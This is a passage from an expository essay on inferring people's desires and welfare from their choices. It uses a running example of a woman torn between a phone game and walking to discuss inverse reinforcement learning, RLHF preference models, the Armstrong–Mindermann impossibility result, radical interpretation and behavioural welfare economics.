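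Shah and colleagues were lukewarm about their own method because its neural network planned imprecisely. For the perfectly rational agent, the system obtained 86.9% of the possible reward when it learned from known rewards, whereas an exact planner that assumed rationality obtained 98.1%. But precise planning did not make up for a badly wrong model of how an agent chooses. The exact planner averaged only 71.9% across all twelve agents, and it obtained 8.7% for the agent whose only fault was noise.

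Designers could use the method for Ines if they already knew what she wanted in some other part of her life and assumed that she makes similar mistakes with her phone. Shah and colleagues call the assumption of a shared planning method very strong, because people may have different biases in different tasks.

### When irrational choices reveal more

Chan and colleagues found that a person's desires are often easier to infer when the person is not fully rational. If Ines always took the better option, thirty evenings of play would show that she valued the game more than walking, but not by how much. Under the Boltzmann rule, the three evenings on which she walked make it possible to estimate the difference.

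Researchers tested whether biases can make a person's rewards easier to infer, using 20 small random environments with 64 possible reward functions. Simulated people made choices with different biases, and a system that knew the correct bias calculated the exact probability of each reward function from those choices. The biases included noise, short-sightedness, optimism, an exaggerated sense of control and a distorted response to gains and losses. With enough data, every type except the last had at least one setting that made the true reward easier to infer than perfectly rational behaviour did. Many settings made it harder, so the result doesn't show that biases usually help.

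In a driving simulation by Chan and colleagues, a short-sighted driver's choices revealed more about her desires than a rational driver's did. The rational driver merged between two cars whether or not she cared a lot about speed, but the short-sighted driver went off the road to overtake the car in front if she cared enough about speed. A system that guessed among the four possible reward functions would have an average error of ln 4, or about 1.386, on the researchers' logarithmic scale. The error was 1.383 for a driver who planned seven steps ahead and 0.690 for one who planned three. The researchers suggest that people could learn to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate tasks to robots.

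All this depends on having the right choice model. When the system wrongly assumed the Boltzmann rule, it often did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. In one grid, a short-sighted agent went to a small nearby reward because it didn't look far enough ahead to find a larger one. A system that assumed noisy rationality inferred that the larger reward could not be worth much more to the agent. Knowing the type of bias usually helped a great deal, even when the system was wrong about how strong the bias was. This is some reason to include a temptation term for Ines, even if nobody can say whether it should be 2 or 3. But the strength matters more than usual in her case, because a term of 2 leaves the game ahead and a term of 3 does not.

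Chan and colleagues used simulated people because they needed to know someone's desires already to check whether a system had inferred them correctly. If they had estimated a real person's desires by assuming the wrong biases or trusting biased reports, their test would have contained the mistake they were trying to detect.

### How much a small error matters

No choice model will describe people perfectly, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model leads to an estimate that is only slightly wrong. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one discouraging and one encouraging result about systems that pick the single reward function that makes the observed choices most likely. This method scales better to large problems than full Bayesian updating.

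When actions vary continuously, a choice model can be arbitrarily close to a person's real behaviour, yet the squared error in the inferred reward can still exceed half the largest possible value. The proof uses a hypothetical person whose behaviour differs from the model only at the actions the system happens to observe. Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely to exist.

The encouraging result assumes strong log-concavity, which roughly means that making an option more rewarding never makes a person less inclined to choose it. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate has become better. Under this assumption, the expected squared error in the reward is at most a fixed multiple of the error in the choice model, which Hong and colleagues measured by how far its predicted probabilities differ from the person's real ones. Improving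 the choice model therefore lowers the upper limit on the expected error in the reward. They acknowledge that the assumption can fail even in simple navigation problems.

The researchers tested this in grids and in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. In the grids, simulated agents were short-sighted or underestimated the chance of slipping. In one Lunar Lander experiment, ten people played the game, and many crashed because they did not allow properly for gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate them and mixed it, in increasing proportions, into a choice model that assumed near-perfect play. As the model came closer to how people played, the system's estimate of where they were trying to land improved steadily.

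This is the only one of these experiments that inferred a goal from real people's behaviour. The system had to infer one number, the position of the landing pad, and its answer was easy to check because the game fixes the goal. An inference about Ines's goal for the evening would be harder to check, because nothing fixes her goal in that way.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, objected that Hong and colleagues measured error by the difference between the reward functions' numbers. That difference can be large when one reward function is twice the other, even though both rank every course of action identically. It can also be tiny when the rankings are opposite, as happens if the two functions consist of tiny numbers with opposite signs. Skalse and Abate therefore used a distance based on rankings, which is 0 when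 two reward functions rank all courses of action the same way, 1 when they rank them in opposite ways, and about 0.5 when they are unrelated.

By this measure, a wrong value of β does no harm. This agrees with Ines's case, where changing β never changed which option ranked highest. But Skalse and Abate proved that if the system is wrong about how much the person discounts the future, or about how the world responds to their actions, it cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5, however small the mistake. Mistakes about discounting are hard to avoid because published estimates of how much people discount vary widely.

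In a simplified version of their example, the game gives Ines a benefit of 2 tonight and does her no harm tomorrow. The system assumes that she counts tomorrow's outcomes at 0.9 of their full value, when she really counts them at 0.95. Under that assumption, her choices would fit equally well with a benefit of 92 tonight and a harm of 100 tomorrow, because 92 − 0.9 × 100 is also 2. If the system settles on those numbers and somebody later applies the correct figure of 0.95, the value of playing becomes 92 − 95 = −3. The system would then conclude that Ines is better off without a game that she enjoys and that does her no harm.

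The example works only with extreme numbers. If the game brought her 4 tonight and took away about 2.2 tomorrow, correcting the discount would change the total only from 2 to about 1.9. A prior that made huge, nearly cancelling rewards improbable would remove much of the danger. Skalse and Abate accept that their analysis concerns the worst case, and that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their results, provided the restriction doesn't exclude the true one. So their theorems show that observed choices and a nearly correct choice model don't guarantee a good estimate, but not that estimates will usually be bad.

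The two choice models differ widely in Ines's case. If she values walking 0.8 more than playing and feels a temptation of 3 to play, she plays on 90% of evenings. The plain Boltzmann rule predicts 31% for someone with her values. Even the encouraging theorem allows a large error when the choice model is this far off.

### Recent work and language models

More recent papers still start from noisy optimality and try to improve on it. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) adds attention, on the view that people plan with a simplified picture of their situation that depends on what they notice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) questions the assumption that a person's behavior stays the same over time. If Ines played for 27 evenings and then walked on the last three because she had learned that the game no longer relaxed her, the Boltzmann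 calculation would give the same 2.2 as if the walks had been scattered through the month. A system that allowed for learning could give more weight to the last three evenings.

Developers of language models make a similar inference from much larger collections of choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, the developers fit a reward function to the comparisons, and they then train the model to produce answers that score well. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) sets out the usual choice model, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

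P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of answer 1 − reward of answer 2)))

This is the Boltzmann rule for two options with β = 1. If people prefer one answer in 90% of comparisons, its reward is ln 9 higher than the other's, as in Ines's case.

The paper describes two ways in which real comparisons break this rule. First, preferences can be circular. A person might prefer answer A to B because it is more accurate, B to C because it is shorter, and C to A because it is friendlier. No set of rewards can score the preferred answer higher in all three comparisons. Second, people differ. If half of them always choose the short answer and half always choose the long one, the comparisons come out even, just as they would if nobody cared about length. According to a result the paper cites, pairwise comparisons cannot reveal how such groups differ, so developers need rankings of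 three or more answers.

Independent mistakes tend to cancel out when many people compare answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that mistakes with a common cause may not. It considers raters in distress, whose condition may affect which answers they favour, especially if they share the same working conditions. As an invented example, if answer A is worse than answer B by 0.2 but the raters' shared state adds 0.5 in A's favour, they will choose A about 57% of the time. Hiring more raters under the same conditions will only make the system more confident that A is better. The paper's own argument is also mathematical and uses illustrative values, so it shows how such a bias could survive but not how large it is in practice.

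*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes adjusting β for each response. A low β means a choice reveals little about what the person values, so the system should learn less from it. Some earlier methods used one β for a whole type of feedback or situation. According to the paper, lowering that shared β also reduces the weight of answers from people who avoided the bias.

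If the designers lower β for all thirty of Ines's evenings because phones are tempting, the estimate still ranks the game above walking. If they lower it almost to zero only for the evenings she played, the estimate depends almost entirely on the three walks and ranks walking higher. But the designers would first need some reason, apart from her choices, to think that playing was the mistake.

### From reward to welfare

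Even a correct reward function would not yet measure Ines's welfare, because the calculation produced only the difference between two options. If a game is worth 2.2 more than a walk, their values could be 5 and 2.8, or −1 and −3.2, and both pairs predict the same choices. A desire theorist who subtracts frustrations from satisfactions needs to know where zero is to tell whether an evening adds to Ines's welfare or only reduces it less than the alternative would.

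The reward function also covers everything that moves Ines to act. Gosling's man would appear to value visiting his acquaintance more than his walk, although only the walk attracted him. An observer could therefore read his choice correctly and still be wrong about which would have benefited him more. A global desire theorist would object that choices on thirty separate evenings reveal little about how Ines wants her evenings to go as a whole, and an idealiser would want to know what she would choose with better information.

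The designers left the temptation term of 3 out of their estimate because they thought it interfered with Ines's choices. But if the game truly appeals to her on those evenings, then on Heathwood's theory that attraction is itself a desire that counts towards her welfare, whatever she thinks of it the next morning. He would add the 3 back, and the game would again be ahead by 2.2 before her regret is counted.

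## Why choices alone cannot tell a desire from a mistake

The plain Boltzmann rule and the version with a temptation term both fitted Ines's thirty evenings, but they gave different answers about whether she valued the game or the walk more. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argued that even an observer who knew everything that watching a person could reveal could not work out what the person wants without a further assumption. A longer record or more refined choice models would therefore not settle which Ines valued more without such an assumption.

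### Planners and reward functions

They describe a person as a pair, (p, R). The reward function R gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner p, their term for a choice model, turns a reward function into a policy, which is a complete rule for what the person does in each situation. Her foresight, biases and lapses all belong to the planner. If π is the policy she really follows, a pair is a possible account of her whenever

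p(R) = π

The observer knows the person's policy π in full, including what she would do in situations that never come up, so watching her longer would add nothing. The only task left is to divide π into what she wants and how she goes about getting it.

By the first theorem, for any reward function R and any policy π, there is a planner that produces π from R. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π no matter which reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for every R. Suppose that Ines now plays her phone game every evening. A woman who wanted only to live in a lighthouse, but whose planner ignored that desire and always chose the game, would behave just as Ines does. The same is true for any other desire.

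The planner in the proof is absurd as a model of human psychology, but the temptation term had a similar effect with a planner that many people would find believable. The second half of the theorem is that any planner capable of producing Ines's behaviour will produce it for some reward function. So designers who settle on her biases first can find desires that, combined with those biases, explain what she does.

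An observer who knows how a person chooses can infer much more about their desires. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) considers people who follow a noisy choice rule, when the observer knows that rule, how they discount the future, and how their world works. Their behaviour then determines the reward function except for a bonus attached to each situation, which they gain on arriving and give back on leaving. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that watching someone in two sufficiently different environments can remove this ambiguity too, leaving only an unknown constant. Without a known choice rule, changing the environment doesn't help, because the person's policy π already specifies what they do in every situation.

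The same point holds for a system that deals in probabilities. To judge how likely Ines's behaviour would be if she had a given reward function, it must add up the possibilities for her planner:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

Her behaviour does not determine P(p), the probability of each planner before anyone has watched her. Suppose there are only two candidates, a plain planner that picks the option she prefers and a contrary one that picks the other. The system assigns the plain planner a probability of 0.9 and starts with no view about which option she prefers. After she chooses the game one evening, it assigns a probability of 0.9 to her preferring the game, and that figure is the same after ten thousand such evenings. If the designers had instead assigned the plain planner a probability of 0.5, the probability that she prefers the game would have remained 0.5 throughout.

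Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise. The comparison works if "ought" means a standard by which Ines's choices can count as mistakes. She may still have desires even if an observer cannot discover them.

### Half of the worst possible loss

If designers settle for a system that does tolerably well for Ines whatever she wants, a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which Armstrong and Mindermann apply to this problem, limits how well that system can do. A policy's regret is how much less it achieves, by the person's true reward function, than the best policy would have. For every policy, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy under any reward function.

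For example, suppose the system decides whether Ines plays or walks one evening, and that either walking is worth 1 to her and playing −1, or the other way round. If it makes her play when walking is worth more to her, the regret is 2, the worst possible. If it tosses a coin, the expected regret is 1 in either case. No method of choosing can get the expected regret below 1 in both cases, because the regrets under a reward function and its opposite always add up to 2.

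The bound covers every conceivable reward function, so it doesn't predict how badly a real system would do. A system with some basis for treating one reward function as more likely than its opposite could be expected to do better.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a similar result about personal archives. If two possible worlds would produce the same archive but call for different actions, any method that uses only the archive will choose wrongly at least half the time in one of them, however long the archive is. According to the paper, personal preferences may still be learnable, since reliable declarations, experiments or justified restrictions on the possibilities could tell the two worlds apart.

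### Three readings of a woman who always plays

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three accounts that fit any policy perfectly. They call the accounts degenerate because none explains anything about the person beyond what she does. For Ines, who now plays every evening, the three accounts are as follows.

| Reading | Value of what she does | Value of anything else | Her planner | What would be best for her by this reading |
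|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Plays whatever the values are | Nothing is better than anything else |
| She wants exactly what she does | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest immediate value | To go on playing |
| She wants the opposite and always errs | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest immediate value | To do anything except play |

All three readings correctly predict what Ines does every evening, but they differ greatly in what they imply the system should do next. The first gives the system no reason to help her. On the second, she has never made a mistake and never could, so if she drank bleach thinking it was water, she would have wanted the bleach. On the third, every ordinary act is also a mistake, so when she looks before crossing the road, she would have preferred not to look.

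The second reading resembles how some economists have inferred preferences from choices, by assuming that people choose what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann think this assumption is often an acceptable approximation, but they point out that failing to reach a goal does not show that someone wanted to fail.

### Why simpler explanations do not help

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists often favour the simplest, a policy called Occam's razor. The degenerate readings look contrived, so one might expect the razor to eliminate them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a complete description of a thing. Under a prior based on this measure, each extra bit of program length halves a theory's initial probability.

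Any pair that fits Ines yields her policy when the planner is applied to the reward function, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. A programmer who had the policy could build any of the degenerate pairs by adding a few lines of code, such as "return this policy whatever the input". The degenerate pairs are therefore very close to the minimum complexity for a pair that fits her.

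Reversing someone's desires also adds only a couple of minus signs to the program. If (p, R) fits Ines's behaviour, so does (−p, −R), in which her values have the opposite sign and her planner pursues the opposite of whatever values it receives. The two reversals cancel, so her behaviour stays the same. Simplicity therefore barely distinguishes a sensible account of Ines from one in which she wants the reverse of everything she seems to want.

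Both steps assume a reasonable programming language, meaning one that can express searching for a maximum and changing a sign briefly. Someone could design a language in which the code for the sensible account of Ines was "0" and the code for every other account was millions of digits long. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but the usual languages can express both operations in short instructions.

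Armstrong and Mindermann argue, though only as a conjecture, that the sensible account is more complex than the degenerate ones. If they are right, preferring simpler accounts would not make these results less of a problem. A sensible account has to specify the size of each bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account that treated this as a bias would need separate figures for chocolate and wine, and for each person. The degenerate accounts need no such figures, because they imply that Ines either never errs or errs by the same amount every time.

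The conjecture is the weakest step. A sensible account of Ines may be complicated, but so is her behaviour. The shortest program that produces her behaviour might work by running something like her desires through something like her planner. Suppose such a program takes 1,000,000 bits and a degenerate reading takes 100 more. The prior then favours the sensible account by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. If instead the sensible account takes 1,000 bits more than the shortest program, and the degenerate reading still takes only 100 more, the prior favours the degenerate reading by a factor of 2⁹⁰⁰. In support of the conjecture, Armstrong and Mindermann point to the long failure of philosophers and economists to find a simple route from behaviour to desires, but they acknowledge that this is not a proof.

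Even if the conjecture is false, the reversed account remains possible. A 20-bit difference in length would put the odds against it at about a million to one. But changing the programming language could shift the lengths by more than 20 bits, and the reversed account might be shorter in a language built around finding minimums instead of maximums.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalising slow programs does not remove the reading on which Ines wants nothing, because it takes no longer to run than her policy. Penalising only the complexity of the reward function favours the same reading, because its reward function is zero everywhere. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three readings, but Armstrong and Mindermann reply that one could then combine them, for instance by saying that on weekdays Ines wants nothing and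 at weekends she wants to do exactly what she does.

Programs that learn from data do not calculate Kolmogorov complexity, which limits what the proof shows about them. According to an editor's note on Armstrong's informal version of the argument, the argument is suggestive, but the proof does not clearly extend to the methods engineers use to keep their models simple. Shah and colleagues trained a neural network on behaviour alone, and it predicted moves well but learned almost nothing about rewards. This is some evidence that the problem arises in practice.

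### What an observer has to assume

The argument requires a system to make some normative assumption, which is an assumption about what counts as a desire and what counts as an error. Observation alone cannot supply it. The system need not assume that people are rational, and assuming perfect rationality would be a poor way to meet the requirement, because Ines is perfectly rational on the reading that she wants to do exactly what she does.

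Designers can make the assumption about the reward function instead of the planner. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, mention earlier researchers who estimated people's driving skill by assuming that drivers do not want to hit obstacles. Someone who keeps hitting them must then be a poor driver. The researchers did not have to assume that the drivers were good at getting what they wanted. Similarly, designers could assume that Ines does not want to lose sleep and infer from her late nights that something is going wrong.

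Schwarzer and colleagues propose a more general method. They collect examples of behaviour for which they already know the rewards and train a program to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without describing the planner. The behaviour can be clumsy or a gesture that shows a goal without achieving it. The program came close to the best possible score on the benchmark by Shah and colleagues. On simulated robot-arm tasks, it inferred rewards about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed.

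This method puts the normative assumption in the examples, because somebody has to say what the people in them wanted. It also works only if the behaviour the program encounters in use is like the behaviour it was trained on, so the program would misread Ines if she went wrong in ways that the people in the examples did not.

It is less clear how much an observer must assume. In the discussion beneath Armstrong's post, one commenter describes going into a kitchen, picking up a knife and making a sandwich, when they could have used the knife on themselves. That one case seems enough to rule out the account on which people want the opposite of what they do. The commenter thought that a few more such constraints and a large set of examples might be enough to find the right account. Armstrong agreed that any particular bad account is easy to exclude, but held that so many others would remain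 that excluding them all would amount to writing down the right answer by hand.

Neither proved their case. Another commenter suggested requiring that the reward function be simple and that the person be good at pursuing it, but noticed that these requirements tend to select things people want only as a means to something else. For example, a system might infer that Ines's deepest desire is to keep her phone charged.

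### Looking inside the person

The theorem's only evidence is behaviour. A complete policy already includes everything a person would say about her desires, so her testimony is not further evidence here, as it ordinarily would be. A planner could also make her misreport her desires every time, so using her testimony requires an assumption about when she is right.

Knowing how a person reaches a decision adds information that their choices don't provide, because two people can behave identically for different reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only one unlikely hand would beat her, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She decides to stay in. She may want the money and think she will probably win because her cards are strong. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win big, and think she will probably lose because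 he seems so confident.

If Alice were a computer program, one could read the code to see which version she is. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in if it is above a half. The other estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and stays in if it is below a half. Reading the code would settle the question, provided that the parts with names like "chance of winning" represent what their names suggest. The parts of a brain have no labels, so someone must decide which of them represent desires.

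Another of Armstrong's examples shows that knowing everything about a mechanism may not be enough to determine what it desires. A simple agent presses one button over and over. When an outsider presses a switch, the agent starts pressing a second button instead, and pressing the switch again reverses the change. The agent might want the first button pressed, in which case the switch interferes with it. It might want the second pressed, in which case the switch frees it. Or the switch might change what it wants. An observer who knows the whole mechanism can describe it in any of these ways. One could reasonably deny that such a simple agent wants anything, but a drug that ended Ines's interest in the phone game would raise the same three possibilities.

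### Davidson and Lewis on reading a mind

The philosopher David Lewis discussed a version of this problem decades earlier. In *Radical interpretation* (1974), he imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history, the particles that compose him and what he would do in other circumstances. He then asked how to work out what Karl believes and desires. Lewis assumed more information than Armstrong and Mindermann's observer has, but he still relied on principles that do not come from the facts about Karl. One is that Karl's actions should make sense as ways of getting what he wants, given what he believes. Another is that his beliefs and desires should be roughly those we would have in his place.

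Donald Davidson went further and held that having beliefs and desires at all requires being largely rational. Ludwig explains why in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*. Nobody can have just one belief. To believe that there is a gun in the desk drawer, a person must also believe that guns fire bullets and that drawers have space in them. Desires likewise explain an action only together with beliefs about how to satisfy them. The less coherent we imagine someone's attitudes to be, the less sure we are that there is anyone there who has attitudes.

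Davidson called people's irrationality a "perturbation of reason", a departure from a pattern that otherwise makes sense. Ludwig applies this to a well-known reasoning test. Students see cards marked E, C, 5 and 4, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They have to turn over as few cards as possible to check whether every card with a vowel has an odd number on its other side. Many choose E and 5. The right answer is E and 4, because a vowel behind the 4 would break the rule.

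The experimenter can call turning over the 5 a mistake only by assuming that the students understand the task and want to solve it. But people in conversation often take a rule like this one to hold in reverse too. If the students thought that every odd number must also have a vowel behind it, turning over the 5 makes sense. A student who just liked the look of the 5 would not have made a mistake either. So psychologists who conclude from such tests that people are irrational have already treated them as rational in most respects.

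These principles exclude two of the three readings of Ines. Someone who wants nothing is not acting on desires, and someone who always does the opposite of what she wants shows none of the pattern that would justify saying she wants those things. The demand for rationality allows the third reading, on which she wants to do exactly what she does, but Lewis's other principle excludes it because no one we know wants each of their movements for its own sake.

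The principles do not settle the dispute that matters most for Ines's evenings, which is whether she values the game or values walking and gives in to temptation. She is largely rational on either interpretation. If being largely rational is part of having desires, two equally good interpretations might even mean that there is no fact about which is right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* reports a similar conclusion about language, W. V. O. Quine's claim that observing speakers of an unknown language cannot yield a uniquely correct translation.

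### Recognising an irrational life plan

On Davidson's view, nobody could recognise an irrational life plan without a background of rationality. In version B, an observer says that Ines is walking the streets because of a prize that does not exist. The observer has to assume that she knows what a prize is, thinks that finishing will bring it, and walks in order to finish. Without those assumptions, her walking would not be a mistake about a prize.

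The conflict in version C also depends on coherence, because the two plans can conflict only if Ines really has both. If she crossed off streets at random and applied for visas to countries she could not name, the observer would have more reason to say she had no plan than to say she had two conflicting ones.

The background need not include a good reason for the plan itself, so an observer can still ascribe version A's plan to Ines. Ludwig notes that philosophers dispute whether practical rationality includes evaluating one's ultimate ends. A theorist can accept everything Davidson says about interpretation and still either count version A's plan towards Ines's welfare or exclude it, because the requirement that she be largely rational applies to her attitudes as a whole and does not disqualify any particular desire.

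Davidson also tried to explain how a mostly rational person can act against her own judgement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, he began with a case in which someone who wants you to come into their garden grows a beautiful flower, and you develop a craving to see it. Their desire caused your craving but was not your reason for it. Davidson suggested that one part of a mind can affect another in the same way, with each part fairly coherent in itself.

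This fits Ines's evenings well. A wish to avoid thinking about work might cause her to crave the game without giving her any reason to play it. But dividing her mind in two does not show which part's desires an AI system should serve. Calling the craving a perturbation assumes that the rest of her is the standard, but an actual-desire theorist would count the desires of both parts.

### The assumptions people share

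People infer one another's desires all the time, and they often agree. Most people who saw Ines leave her phone at work on purpose, for example, would conclude that she wanted to play less. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. Armstrong proposes finding these assumptions and giving them to the system.

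The assumptions are hard to find. If researchers study how people judge one another, they are observing behaviour again, and the theorem applies to the judges as well. Someone who calls Ines weak-willed might be sincere, mistaken or trying to sound wise. Researchers might have to find the assumptions only once, since the same ones would help the system understand everybody, but finding them the first time would be no easier. Looking inside the brain might help, though researchers would still need assumptions about which processes represent desires.

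People also agree less than the proposal requires. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In other studies, people disagreed about which answer to a decision problem was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions can also affect what people say about their own values. A system built on shared assumptions would therefore need a rule for choosing whose assumptions to use and when to ask for them.

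Wider agreement could still mislead, because people may share a prejudice as easily as an insight. Ines's neighbours might all think that nobody could really want to walk every street of a city and conclude that she must be lonely or unwell. Lewis's principle that Karl should want roughly what we would want in his place makes interpretation possible, but it creates the same danger because it counts against any unusual desire. If designers build such an assumption into a system, they may exclude version A's plan without deciding that plans need reasons, because the system would report that Ines does not have the desire.

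Lewis later wrote, in his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), that he had stated the question "in an unduly individualistic way", which would have been right only if Karl were a unique being. Evidence about other people is useful. Knowing how thousands of people had felt after giving up a phone game would help a system interpret Ines's regret. Such evidence would help much less with interpreting her walking, since hardly anyone else does it.

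### Inferring one desire from another

de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, finds more help in the structure of people's desires, which he calls values. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin does not want a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never met the man or seen him near a scorpion. The cousin presumably wants to stay healthy, and a scorpion would threaten that. De Font-Reaulx argues that many desires depend on more basic ones in this way, so a system that has learned some of them can work out others that a person has never acted on.

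He puts the idea in a formula. The total value that a person places on an outcome is its intrinsic value, r, plus the difference she expects it to make to other things she values:

V(outcome) = r(outcome) + expected difference to everything else

In version B, suppose finishing the streets is worth 2 to Ines for its own sake and the prize is worth 10. She thinks she has a 90% chance of the prize if she finishes and no chance if she doesn't. Finishing is then worth 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11. A system that stored only the 11 could predict she would keep walking. A system that also stored how the 11 was made up could calculate that it would fall to 2 if she learned the truth, assuming the news did not change her love of walking.

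De Font-Reaulx objects that ordinary reward functions record how much a person values an outcome but not why. If a system sees a woman choose a flu vaccination and concludes that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, it cannot infer that she wants to avoid flu.

The structure does not solve the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raise. If every intrinsic value in the formula changes sign, every total changes sign too. A reversed Ines would place an intrinsic value of −2 on finishing and −10 on the prize, and finishing would be worth −11 to her in total. Her values would support one another just as well, but she would be walking towards something she dreaded. De Font-Reaulx assumes that people act to get what they want, and he suggests that a system should use what it already knows about someone's beliefs and desires to interpret new behaviour. If it knows that a man hates anchovies, it can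 guess that he took a tin of them by mistake. But the system needs a correct reading of the person before it can use this method, and the method does not supply that first reading.

It is also less useful when a desire doesn't depend on anything else. Someone who knew that Ines enjoys maps and fresh air would not predict that she wants to walk every street, and in version A she cannot say what connects them. In version C, a system that learned of her plan to emigrate might infer that she no longer cares about finishing, because she cannot do both, when in fact she still cares despite the conflict.

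De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a system should do when it finds that a desire rests on a false belief. He describes someone who wants to smoke only because they think it barely affects their health, and asks whether an AI should help them do it. For Ines in version B, his formula gives 11 with her present beliefs and 2 with true ones. A welfare theorist has to say which figure measures how much finishing would benefit her.

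## How economists decide which choices are mistakes

To help Ines in version B, a system has to decide whether to follow the choices she makes while she believes in the prize or the ones she would make if she knew the truth. Economists face similar decisions when they use people's choices to judge whether a policy benefits those people. They traditionally assumed that people choose consistently, but experiments have found many choices that depend on details with no obvious bearing on anyone's interests. Behavioural welfare economics tries to measure welfare despite this, usually by working out which choices to trust.

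*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a typical experiment. Some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others received a mug and then said at what prices they would sell it back. Students in both groups would go home with either a mug or money, yet the median valuation of the mug was $3.12 in the first group and $7.12 in the second. The gap looks irrational, but we can't tell from it whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high. Everyday choices can be just as unstable. *Can welfare economics avoid paternalism after the behavioural turn?* (Thoma, 2022) gives the example of someone whose choice of milk depends on the coffee machine's default setting.

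### A rule that never overrules a choice

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed a rule that economists can apply without explaining such choices. They describe each choice by a set of options, X, and a circumstance, d, which may affect what the person chooses but which the economist does not count as part of what she gets. C(X, d) stands for whatever she is willing to choose from X in that circumstance. The rule is:

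x is better than y if y is not in C(X, d) for any admitted (X, d) in which both x and y are available

In other words, she never chooses y when she could have x. For someone who gave both valuations of the mug, the rule implies only that it is worth between $3.12 and $7.12 to her.

Suppose Ines plays her game whenever her phone is on the kitchen table and goes walking whenever she has locked it in a drawer. She keeps the key, so she could play on those evenings too. She has chosen each activity when the other was available, so the rule does not rank them. If economists exclude the evenings with the phone on the table, the rule ranks walking as better for her, and if they exclude the evenings with the phone in the drawer, the rule ranks the game as better. Excluding a circumstance can add rankings like these but never removes any.

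The rule cannot produce a circular ranking. Suppose that when Ines has only two options, she chooses a walk over the game, the game over a novel, and the novel over a walk, and that she chooses the walk when she has all three. The rule then ranks the walk above the game and the game above the novel, but it doesn't rank the novel against the walk, because she has chosen each when the other was available. A circular ranking would require her to choose nothing when offered all three, and she always chooses something.

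Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any other rule of this kind that ranks more options will sometimes rank an available alternative above the option a person chose in an admitted circumstance. Their rule never does this, so a system that followed it could never count a different option as an improvement on what Ines chose in a circumstance it admitted. Any correction has to happen earlier, when somebody decides which circumstances to admit.

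### Whether the drawer is part of the evening

Someone must also decide which features of a choice belong to the option and which belong to the circumstance. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking which features would stay the same if somebody else chose for the person. A car is red whoever picks it, so its colour belongs to the option. The time at which Ines chooses does not carry over when a system chooses for her, so it belongs to the circumstance.

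The phone's position is harder to classify. If seeing the phone only makes her think of playing, its position is a circumstance. But if seeing it leaves her with a craving that spoils her walk, walking with the phone out and walking with it locked away are different outcomes, and her choices don't conflict. On this reading, when she locks the drawer she is choosing between two kinds of evening, and she chooses the walk.

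If the phone's position is only a circumstance, locking the drawer is a choice about how to choose. Bernheim and Rangel deny that such choices can settle which of her other choices to trust. She locks the drawer at breakfast, when she is far from the temptation. Some would say this distance protects her from lapses, while others would say people appreciate a reward properly only when it is close. Trusting the breakfast decision over the evening one takes a side in that dispute, and if we appealed to a further choice between the two, we would have to justify trusting that choice as well.

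### Grounds for leaving a choice out

The clearest reason to exclude a choice is that the person misunderstood her options. Bernheim and Rangel mention American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road, though they know that traffic comes from the right. Calling this a mistake because the visitors obviously want to live is circular, since economists who argue this way infer what people really want from the choices that are not mistakes.

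In a later article, Bernheim avoids this circle by setting two conditions for calling a choice a mistake. The person must misunderstand her options or their consequences, given the information she has, and she must choose differently when she understands them correctly. His example is a woman who has seen apples in a red box and pears in a yellow one. She misremembers the pears as bananas and picks the yellow box. This is a mistake only if she would choose apples over pears.

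The evenings with the phone on the table would be suspect if seeing it made Ines misjudge the game. A researcher could ask her how long she expects to play and how much she expects to enjoy it, then compare her answers with what happens. If she expects to play for ten minutes and plays for two hours, that is some reason to exclude those evenings. If she is right about both, her regret alone does not justify excluding them, in Bernheim's view, because relying on regret arbitrarily favours the later point of view.

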